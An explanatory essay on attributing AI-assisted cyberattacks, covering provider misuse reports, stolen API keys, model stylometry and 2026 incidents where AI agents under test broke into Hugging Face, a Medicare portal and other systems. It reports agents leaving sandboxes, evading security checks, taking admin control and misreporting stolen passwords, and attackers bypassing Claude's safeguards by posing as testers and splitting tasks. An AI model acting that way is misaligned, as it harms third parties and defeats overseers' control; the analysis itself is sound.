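Investigators can use AI too, and a model can read far more code and old reports than any team of analysts. Tests in 2025 found that the models of the time were poor at spotting deception. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave 15 models a range of security tasks, including false flag detection. They scored this task by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it catches):

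F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, scoring 0.679 out of 1, and the runner-up scored 0.672. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.501 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.486. Models trained specially for security work did no better, with scores from 0.286 to 0.582.

If GPT-5's precision and recall were equal, it missed about a third of the false flags, and about a third of the cases it called false flags were not. Its F1 score may still overstate its ability. In a test where half the cases are false flags, a program that answers "false flag" every time has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. GPT-5 would have beaten that program by about 0.01.

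GPT-5 was much better at linking an attack to a threat group, with an accuracy of 89%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests a dangerous combination. A model that is good at recognising Lazarus's traces but bad at judging whether they are genuine would probably reach the conclusion the GRU wanted. Meng and colleagues found that models relied too much on superficial resemblances, for example by treating a widely available tool as proof of a particular group. Contradictory reports were another common problem, and there were many of them after Olympic Destroyer.

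Models also had trouble just reading the evidence. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested whether models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral could extract basic facts, such as the group responsible and how it got in, from 350 real threat reports averaging about 3,000 words. Precision was 0.76, so about a quarter of the extracted facts were wrong. Earlier studies had reported up to 0.97, but on single sentences and short paragraphs. A full report often mentions several groups for comparison, and the models confused them with the culprit. The models could give different answers to the same question, and were overconfident. The experiment contained no deliberate deception, which would presumably have made the results worse.

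Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in December 2026. As with WhisperGate, new models may repeat answers about the old cases from their training data, so new tests would need false flags that nobody has written about.

A stronger model can still misattribute an intrusion if it compares it only with published reports. Rani and Shukla's AURA system searches the web when it finds nothing relevant in its library of reports. But a forger can read the same reports, and might publish a false one for the system to find.

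## What evidence the use of AI leaves behind

A forger who asks an AI model to check a false flag for mistakes describes the forgery to the model's provider, which may keep the conversation. Using AI can therefore create new evidence while removing the old kind, and some of the new evidence is more revealing than anything a victim could find in its own logs.

### What a provider knows about its customers

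An AI provider usually knows how a customer paid, and when and from which internet addresses the customer connected. It may also have the customer's prompts (instructions to the model). An intruder may have stated the reason for the operation in a prompt, in plain words that a victim's logs would not contain.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of Chinese speakers targeted roughly fifty organisations and broke into an education-technology company, among others. Anthropic thought they probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two as undergraduates at a university in the province. It knew that one had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this,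 but people who use a chatbot for hacking may well use it for job applications too.

Such details would have helped the investigators who were looking for Viktor, but they don't settle who the students worked for, if anyone. The group's AI agents collected foreign military publications around the clock, which suggests a government customer. But its members reserved their hands-on hacking for victims inside China, which would be a little odd for a foreign intelligence operation. In a separate case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles. A provider's records can lead directly to a person or firm but may not identify their client, who could have given the order by phone.

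The strongest example of new evidence replacing old is the same report's case of a Russian espionage group. Its agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. A sample shared by defenders would soon have been useless for recognising the next version. But Anthropic could see the rewriting itself, and plans to attack more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine or military drones. It judged its findings consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for Cozy Bear. Anthropic still relied partly on other people's attribution to link the account to the group.

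### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts it found and notified victims and the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

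Human operators chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its tasks. They told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the attack into pieces that each looked harmless. In one sequence in Anthropic's full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack and using it. The operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next step. Anthropic estimated from the number and timing of requests that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A victim could not have made this estimate, because it would have seen the intrusion but not the exchanges with Claude.

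Claude also kept notes on the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and how far the attack had got, so that an operator could resume later or hand over to somebody else. These notes would be excellent evidence if they were reliable, but Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. An investigator who trusted the notes might have counted thefts that never happened.

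The public reports barely explain why Anthropic blamed China. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets were ones the Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The users mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared not to work on a Chinese holiday. Klein said he also had evidence he could not disclose.

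All the evidence Klein described is traditional, though Anthropic saw the working hours in its own usage records. The activity kept to those hours because a person had to approve each stage. An agent that needed no approval could have worked through the night and the holiday. The overlap in infrastructure is probably the best of these clues, but nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can tell how large it was.

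The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic's report for containing no indicators of compromise. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said it gave no hint about the attribution. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, the American cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

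Readers also had no records against which to check Anthropic's figures. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second", then changed this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The second rate is lower by a factor of hundreds or more.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model that no American company was watching. Saade therefore suspected that the attackers wanted to be noticed. That's possible, but the Russian spies and the Hunan students also used Claude, and there is no obvious sign that they wanted publicity. They may have preferred the better tool and hoped that nobody would look.

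Anthropic was more open in its September 2026 report, which publishes technical indicators for several cases, including addresses the attackers used. Other companies can compare these with their own logs, but Anthropic has not released the prompts.

### When the account belongs to somebody else

Programs normally access a commercial model with an API key, a code that works like a password and identifies the customer to bill. Anyone who steals the key can therefore use the model for attacks under that customer's name. Anthropic found that a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' real owners. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other victims.

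Attackers can also buy access from resellers, register with foreign phone numbers or keep changing accounts. In May 2026 Google described a professional trade in anonymous access, with software that registers accounts automatically. If a reseller sends many customers' requests through one account, the provider sees unrelated work mixed together, paid for by the reseller.

This makes a new kind of false flag possible. Suppose Doria steals an API key from a software company that works for Boravia's interior ministry, then uses it to attack Astria. The provider's records would be genuine, but they would show a Boravian government contractor attacking Astria. Stealing a key is much easier than taking over an intelligence service's servers, as Turla did, because companies often leave keys in public code by mistake.

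The provider has some chance of noticing that a key has been stolen. If a customer's account has been used for two years to get help with payroll software and is suddenly used to break into hospitals from a different network address, the change is suspicious. Anthropic evidently worked out that the hacktivist was using stolen keys. A patient thief who stole a security firm's key, used it during the firm's working hours and connected through the firm's network would be much harder to detect.

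### Traces of an automated attack

On 16 November 2026, Google announced what it believed was the first cyberattack that AI had run from start to finish without human supervision. As of September, according to SiliconANGLE, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack used against a real target.

Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google's researchers found a system, which Google calls exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed, together with data stolen from victims. When a software company publishes a fix, the system compares the old code with the new, identifies the weakness that the fix removed, writes an attack and tries it on machines that nobody has updated yet. The stolen data pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had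 broken into.

The headline of *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) attributes the attack about as specifically as the evidence allows. Google named no group or state. It relied on Russian comments in the code, including an instruction in a configuration file to enter API keys there and not in a chat. A model usually writes comments in the language of the person who asked for the code, so the comments can indicate that person's language even if a model wrote all of the code. But such comments are easy to fake, and many Russian speakers live outside Russia. The server also contained a script that deleted other attackers' tools from hacked websites, which looks more like competition between criminals than espionage.

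The API keys could be more useful than the comments. Exploit_agent used leading commercial models as well as models on its operator's own machines, so a key could lead investigators to an account and perhaps a payment, though the account might belong to someone whose key the operator had stolen.

Otto reports that AI hacking tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. An agent that tries every approach it can think of fills the victim's logs with failed attempts, which makes the attack easier to notice and reconstruct. These traces are much less useful for identifying the operator, because two unconnected groups running the same free software will fail in much the same ways.

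### Instructions in plain language

AI agents leave a new source of evidence in the written instructions and notes they often rely on, because a model doesn't otherwise remember what it did in an earlier session. In September 2026 Techzine reported on a criminal who had set up an attack system inside a victim's own cloud account, with prepared instruction files called AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md. The campaign stole thousands of other people's passwords and keys in less than six hours. A victim who recovers files like these may be able to read what the agent was supposed to do, which they would learn from ordinary malware only after much analysis.

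Some malware contains the prompts it sends to an AI model. CSIS gives the example of LAMEHUG, which the Russian group APT28 built to query a model while it gathered information on a victim's machine. Anyone who captured the program could read its prompts.

AI agents also make careless mistakes. Unit 42 reports that the Zhuhai operator's workspace became public because the agent started a file server in its home directory. A human hacker might have made the same mistake, but would have kept far fewer notes for investigators to read.

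Attackers can learn to delete or encrypt these files, and they can also plant fake ones. A model could write a folder of instructions in Farsi, with a list of targets and mentions of a colonel, in a few seconds. Such a folder could be unusually persuasive because it would read like a confession. Investigators should probably give such files much weight only if they match what the agent did and came from somewhere the attacker didn't expect anyone to look.

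Other traces show only that somebody used AI. In *Google stopped a zero-day hack that it says was developed with AI*, Bonifield mentions an attack program containing a severity score that an AI model had apparently made up. Hardly any human programmer would invent an official-looking score for a secret attack, so the score is a good sign that AI wrote the code. It doesn't point to one suspect over another unless only one of them uses AI.

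### What GREYVIBE's use of AI didn't hide

The Finnish security company WithSecure (2026) announced in May that it had found a previously unknown group, GREYVIBE, which had been attacking Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses since at least August 2025. The group used AI at almost every stage: making pictures for fake adult-club websites, writing malware and the scripts that disguised it, setting up servers, and producing commands to run on victims' machines. Hassan Nejad's *GREYVIBE* reports signs that the group used ChatGPT, Google Gemini and the image generator Ideogram.

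These operators used AI but still left evidence about who they were. WithSecure found Russian comments in the code, Russian-language control panels, and evidence that the operators talked to each other in Russian and translated to and from Ukrainian. Their computers and servers were set to Moscow time, and several months of their activity fitted Moscow office hours. The hours alone would prove little, but combined with the language and the Ukrainian targets, they make a good case that the operators were Russian speakers serving Russian interests.

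WithSecure was also able to observe the group for an extended period because LegionRelay, a program the group had probably written with a model's help, had design flaws that exposed part of the system behind it. Much of the evidence about the group's targets and habits therefore came from the attackers' failure to check the AI's work. Better models may make fewer such errors, and Hassan Nejad rates the group as only low to moderately sophisticated.

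The study is less conclusive about who the operators work for. WithSecure has high confidence that their activities match Russian state interests, but cannot say whether they are employees, contractors or part of a mixed team. Several clues suggest criminal involvement, including the group's use of a few infected machines to mine cryptocurrency. WithSecure has moderate confidence that the group has links to criminals, but only low to moderate confidence that its members include current or former criminals.

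It also found no definite link to any known group. GREYVIBE may be new, or it may be an old group that replaced its tools with AI-written ones. Hassan Nejad thinks AI may help attackers avoid reusing code that would connect them with earlier operations. So AI may have hidden the group's past without hiding its language, working hours or targets. Astria could name Boravia on this sort of evidence, but would have trouble deciding which ministry to blame.

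### Recognising the model from its code

Code stylometry tries to identify programmers from their habits, such as how they name things or arrange a loop. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a program on entries to a Google coding contest. It picked the right author 98% of the time from 250 candidates, and 94% of the time from 1,600. The conditions were favorable because the contestants solved the same problems, each worked alone, and the true author was always among the candidates. Malware often has several authors, and investigators may have no sample of the culprit's work.

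Code written by a model can show the model's habits instead of the programmer's. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray and colleagues collected 32,000 short C programs from eight models. Their classifier identified which of five leading models had written a program about 95% of the time, and it could usually distinguish even closely related models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) extended the test to 20 models and reached 88.5% accuracy. The method still worked after the researchers removed comments and changed names in the code, which suggests that models also differ in how they structure programs.

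These are good results, but they share some of the weaknesses of the older ones. A classifier trained to recognize 20 models will attribute code to one of them even if a twenty-first wrote it. New models appear every few weeks, and attackers can have one model rewrite another's code. The tests also used ordinary programs that nobody had tried to disguise.

More importantly, identifying the model does not identify its user. In the Heron case, widespread imitation and a larger pool of suspects had left the investigators only 27% sure that Heron attacked the hospital, or odds of 0.375 to 1. Suppose they now learn for certain which model wrote the malware. Heron uses that model in 60% of its intrusions, and other attackers use it in 40% of theirs. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the odds become:

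0.375 × 1.5 ≈ 0.56

That is a probability of about 36%. The classifier could be perfect and the investigators would still think Heron was probably innocent.

A rare model would be much better evidence. If Heron had built its own, and only 2% of other attackers' intrusions involved it, the ratio would be 30 and the probability about 92%. A state that trains a private model to stay out of a provider's records may therefore leave investigators a distinctive trace. They would first need samples of code the model had written in operations already attributed to Heron, and would have to be sure that nobody had stolen the model.

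### Models that leave no provider records

If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider sees their prompts or can cut off their access. The table shows how much the evidence depends on where the model runs.

| How the attacker runs the model | Who has useful records | Who could get them |
|---|---|---|
| Own account with an American provider | The provider | The provider, and American police with a court order |
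| Stolen or resold access | The provider, under another customer's name | The same people, who may at first blame the wrong customer |
| Own account with a Chinese provider | The provider | The provider and the Chinese authorities |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | The hosting company, which may know who paid but not see the prompts | The hosting company and the authorities in its country |
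| Open-weight model on the attacker's own machines | The attacker | Anyone who seizes the machines, breaks into them or finds them exposed |

In August 2026, TeamT5 described Chinese state-affiliated groups that had used open models such as DeepSeek for reconnaissance and malware development. According to Lee, the models wrote attack code and gathered a thousand internet addresses. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". The low guardrails make it attractive to attackers even apart from the missing records, because they spend less time persuading it to help.

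Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, thinks the important change is in who can see the attacker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on the misuse of their models, but the companies behind the Chinese models do not. An attacker who switches from Claude to DeepSeek is therefore no longer visible to companies that would probably tell Washington. If the attacker uses DeepSeek's own online service, there may be records, but Beijing is much better placed than Washington to get them. Lee contrasts this with QScan, which people built before AI agents could do such work and which relied on central domains that the FBI was able to seize.

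The argument is right about providers, but investigators have other sources of evidence. TeamT5 could still connect the attacks with Chinese state-affiliated groups, although no American provider had the attackers' prompts. Payment trails, intercepted calls and human sources also don't depend on which model an attacker uses. Investigators lose the new evidence that a provider would hold and are left with what they would have had anyway, minus whatever the AI has removed. In the Taiwan intrusion, investigators could not even find out which model had run the agents.

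Attackers who worry least about being caught may keep using the most convenient commercial model, while a state that plans to break an AI agreement has strong reason to run models on its own hardware. Investigators could then use provider records to solve many ordinary cases, but few of those that matter most for a treaty. Exploit_agent's mix of commercial and local models suggests that at least some attackers still find the commercial ones worth the risk.

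### Can a provider be a neutral witness?

A provider that discloses an attack is also protecting its business. Admitting that criminals or spies used its product is embarrassing, which is a reason to believe that the misuse took place. But a company that has decided to go public may prefer to have been outwitted by a foreign state rather than by a student. It may also like the suggestion that its model can do the work of a team of experts, which Klein put at about ten people.

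Anthropic and Google both sell AI, and both combine their warnings with advice to use it for defence. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the threat alongside a Google defensive product that runs on the company's Gemini models. Anthropic has also argued publicly for tight limits on selling AI chips to China, so a Chinese official is unlikely to regard it as impartial. None of this shows that either company got an attribution wrong, and their advice on defence may be good.

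The less visible problem is selection, since a provider can count only the misuse it detects and decides which cases to publish. Anthropic says that none of its 2026 cases involved its most powerful models, except one in which a customer was illicitly copying a model's abilities. This may be because its safeguards work, or because people who got past them also evaded detection. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the records, which would expose the private conversations of many innocent customers.

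An AI provider is least able to give neutral evidence about an attack when its own system is suspected of carrying it out. After an OpenAI agent hacked the development platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI presumably held the fullest record of what the agent had done.

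## Intrusions by AI agents that no government ordered

Investigators usually look for somebody who wanted the operation to happen, asking who benefits, who gave the order and whose working hours match the timing of the activity. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations although nobody had told them to. Questions about motive were of little use in these cases, and the victims mostly learned who was responsible because the companies running the agents came forward.

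### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its network and reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know which model the attacker had used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models were being tested on hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

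OpenAI's technical report of August fills in most of what happened between the two announcements.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into its production systems; it detects and stops them | Doesn't realise that the agents are its own |
| 16 | Announces the intrusion | Has not connected it with its tests |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
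| 19 | Has named no suspect | Gets an alert about agents in its own network, but sees no link |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved, and makes contact |
| 21 | Its chief executive sees no malicious intent | Announces that its models were responsible |

On 17 July, then, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim of its own agents.

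The two companies compared records to determine whether they were investigating the same incident. Matching credentials suggested that they were, but the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI wrote only that the match made it "possible" that the incidents were the same. Hugging Face then reported that its evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an account on an outside service where the agents had stored files, which made a coincidence very unlikely.

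Hugging Face's own evidence therefore contained a clue that pointed to OpenAI. But Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. A server name would not have justified an accusation, because a hacker who had broken into OpenAI, or wanted to frame it, could have left the same trace.

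OpenAI was also lucky. The alert on 19 July came from activity inside its own network that had played no part in the breach, and its staff found the link while investigating the alert. OpenAI (2026) correctly announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the team did so a week after the intrusion ended and three days after the victim had announced it.

Hugging Face had considered whether the unknown model was a commercial one whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an open-weight one with no restrictions. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself for the test, and most of the activity came from a research model it had never released. An investigator choosing between Hugging Face's two explanations, however carefully, would have been wrong. The best clue in Hugging Face's announcement was that the agents' software seemed to come from a tool for security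 research.

The agents also behaved in ways that investigators normally take as signs of a hostile human. They evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and Hugging Face had to separate decoy activity from real damage among more than 17,000 recorded events. But a Hugging Face employee quoted in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, found that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. In hindsight this looks like caution, but on 16 July it would also have been consistent with a spy preparing for a later attack.

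### Incidents that took months to come out

Hugging Face at least knew that somebody had broken in, but other victims found out much later, when the company whose model had done it told them.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model entered a restricted part of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That delay includes both the time OpenAI took to notice the intrusion and the time it then took to report it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident publicly on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government too.

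OpenAI admitted responsibility, but what the model had done remained unsettled. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model had been researching public healthcare costs. OpenAI said the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese called the incident a hack and said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. Both sides said there was no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

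Anthropic started looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI's announcement in July. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and one model attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

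The Next Web reports that Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and the models were running without the cyber safeguards of released products. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

A search like this can also turn up incidents that the victim never noticed. Suppose an agent in a test submits false information through a form on an Astrian ministry's website, and the ministry's filter deletes it as spam. Nobody in Astria would try to find out who sent it, so the case would stay unattributed unless the laboratory found it in its own records.

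Self-disclosure can therefore solve cases that no outside investigator would open. But the company must keep good records, search them and be willing to publish embarrassing results. A laboratory that worked in secret for a government might only keep the records.

### When a state answers for a private laboratory

There is no sign that the US government instructed, directed or controlled the laboratories in any of these tests. Under the rules of state responsibility, the entry into the Medicare service was therefore almost certainly not an act of the United States, even though the model belonged to an American company and the system to the Australian government.

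A government contract would not necessarily change this. Suppose Boravia's interior ministry pays a laboratory to measure how well an agent can hack, and the agent leaves the test environment and breaks into an Astrian port. The ministry ordered the test but not the break-in. If the ministry's own staff had run the test, Boravia would probably be responsible for the break-in, because a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their orders.

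Government bodies run such tests. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported hacking by AI models during its own testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". A court would look mainly at what the institute's staff did, not at what the agent believed. It might also have to decide whether an agent's unplanned act counts as the conduct of the official who started the agent. It would be odd if a state could escape responsibility by using a machine it couldn't control.

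"It was an accident" is not a general defence either. The law of state responsibility has no overall requirement of intent, so whether intent matters depends on the obligation the state broke. A state can plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to comply. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, and starting the agent might well have caused it.

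If the laboratory is private, Astria's better complaint is that Boravia breached its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care to stop harm from its territory. In the classic case, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel in 1946 and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

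An AI case could work in a similar way, and would depend on what the government knew. In June 2026 American officials could fairly say they had no reason to expect an OpenAI model to enter a Medicare server, but they would struggle to say the same about a similar incident now. Due diligence might then require the government to make laboratories isolate their tests, monitor them, report escapes within days and preserve the records. A state that had done all this would not be in breach just because an agent escaped. However, Britain and Israel, among others, doubt that due diligence is yet a binding rule in cyberspace, and the required level of care is unsettled.

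Domestic law has gaps as well. The Next Web notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty begins only once a model is on the market, so it did not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, which was never put on the market. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

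### Accident, negligence or a false claim

A government that says "our laboratory's agent did this, and nobody meant it to" could be telling the whole truth, leaving out that the laboratory had ignored warnings, or lying about an attack it ordered. The victim can rarely tell from its own logs which is true, because the three cases differ in what people at the laboratory knew and asked for.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, but the company was probably negligent, because staff had seen warning signs before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI made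 some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Platformer argues that laboratories are responsible for their models' behaviour even if they can't fully control it. This seems right, since doubts about control are a reason to watch a test more closely. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI was legally negligent.

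Outsiders got some access to the evidence. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the intrusion, so it suits the question of whether the agents acted without orders, but it excludes the warnings in May and June, which matter most to a charge of negligence.

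A false claim of accident would be harder to expose than a forged clue in malware, because the records supporting it could be genuine. Boravia could deliberately give an agent a test whose answers are on an Astrian ministry's server, isolate the agent poorly and wait for it to break in. The records would contain no order to attack anybody. Astria would have to ask why Boravia chose that test, who read the stolen data, and how quickly the laboratory stopped the agent. It would also look for repeated incidents, since one agent escaping into a defence ministry may be an accident, but a third case would be hard to explain that way.

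Even a true explanation may fail to convince. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States admitted responsibility, apologised, blamed faulty maps and later paid compensation. China knew who had dropped the bombs but never accepted the explanation.

An escaped AI agent could cause just as much suspicion. After the Hugging Face breach, Stella Biderman, who heads the AI research group EleutherAI, told the Washington Post, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare."

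### What the US-China incident channel would need

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is meant for cases like these. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have not agreed which incidents they should tell each other about, or what either should do after hearing of one. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, either country could then mistake a technical event for an attack.

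The summer's incidents show why the criteria are hard to write. If the rule required reporting only serious harm, the United States would probably not have had to report an incident like the Medicare one to China, because the model apparently reached no patient records. Yet Australia's prime minister called that incident a hack. A government that finds an intruder in its network doesn't know at first how much harm the intruder has done or will do.

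A rule based on the kind of system entered would probably work better. Each side could promise to report any unauthorised entry by one of its AI agents into the other's government networks, power grid or military systems, however little damage it did. Some reports would be trivial, and each would reveal a weakness in a laboratory's security to a rival. Still, officials can ignore a trivial report much more easily than an unexplained intruder in a command network.

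*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria anywhere for deciding when an AI incident needs more than a national response. It proposes a common framework that would still let each country respond under its own laws. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the United States and China first agree on definitions and notification procedures, then exchange information routinely and review incidents together after they happen.

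Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that a lightweight but formal system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents is relatively achievable. Such a system would need staff at all hours, though. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses a frequently suggested model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. These centers are open around the clock and pass on notices of missile launches, among other things. However, a government would not know about an agent's escape in advance, as it does with its own missile tests.

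Slow detection may therefore be a bigger problem than slow diplomacy. In an earlier Lawfare argument for an AI hotline, the American military uses it to tell China that a malfunctioning drone's behaviour was unintended. A navy usually notices when it loses contact with a drone, but OpenAI needed a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Washington can't send a warning in that time if the laboratory responsible hasn't noticed anything.

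When a warning does come early, it is fairly good evidence that the intrusion was an accident. Suppose a Boravian agent gets into the controls of an Astrian dam, and Astria thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Within the hour, before Astria has accused anyone, Boravia calls to say that the agent escaped from a test. Astria believes Boravia would make this call 50% of the time after an accident and 10% of the time after an attack, since an attacker would usually rather stay hidden. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the call raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 83%.

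If Boravia calls only after Astria has traced the agent to the laboratory, the call is much weaker evidence of an accident. Boravia would then claim an accident in nearly every case, say 90% of the time if the claim were true and 80% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which raises the probability of an accident from 50% to only 53%.

The agreement can also weaken the evidence that a prompt report provides. If it excused every incident that a state reported within a day, attackers would have a reason to report too. If the chance that an attacker reports promptly rose from 10% to 40%, a prompt report would raise the probability that no government ordered the intrusion to only about 56%. Reporting promptly should probably get Boravia a consultation and some patience, but it wouldn't settle whether Boravia broke the agreement.

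An early report is also likely to be incomplete. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach described a "materially different attack path" from the victim's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A week later, OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services. Two friendly American companies could resolve such discrepancies by comparing logs. Beijing might take such corrections as evidence of a cover-up, so the two governments would do well to agree beforehand that a first report may be wrong and that the sender must update it.

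The joint review would be the place to test a claim that an intrusion was accidental. Chinese officials would want to see the agent's instructions, its complete logs and any earlier warnings, while an American laboratory would be reluctant to show a rival how its unreleased models work. The two sides could use outside reviewers they both trusted, but the reviewers would need to choose for themselves which months to examine.

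## How an accusation can persuade other states

Reviewers whom both sides trust would also help when a state flatly denies an accusation. Astria's cabinet may be sure that Boravia broke an AI agreement, but the other parties haven't seen Astria's intelligence, and Astria wants them to take its word and give up trade or start a dispute with Boravia. Governments have faced this problem before, in disputes over commercial hacking, chemical weapons and North Korean plutonium.

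### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 16 September 2015 President Obama called the alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later he and Xi promised that their governments would not steal intellectual property by hacking, or "knowingly support" such theft, in order to give companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cyber investigations, meet twice a year and set up a hotline.

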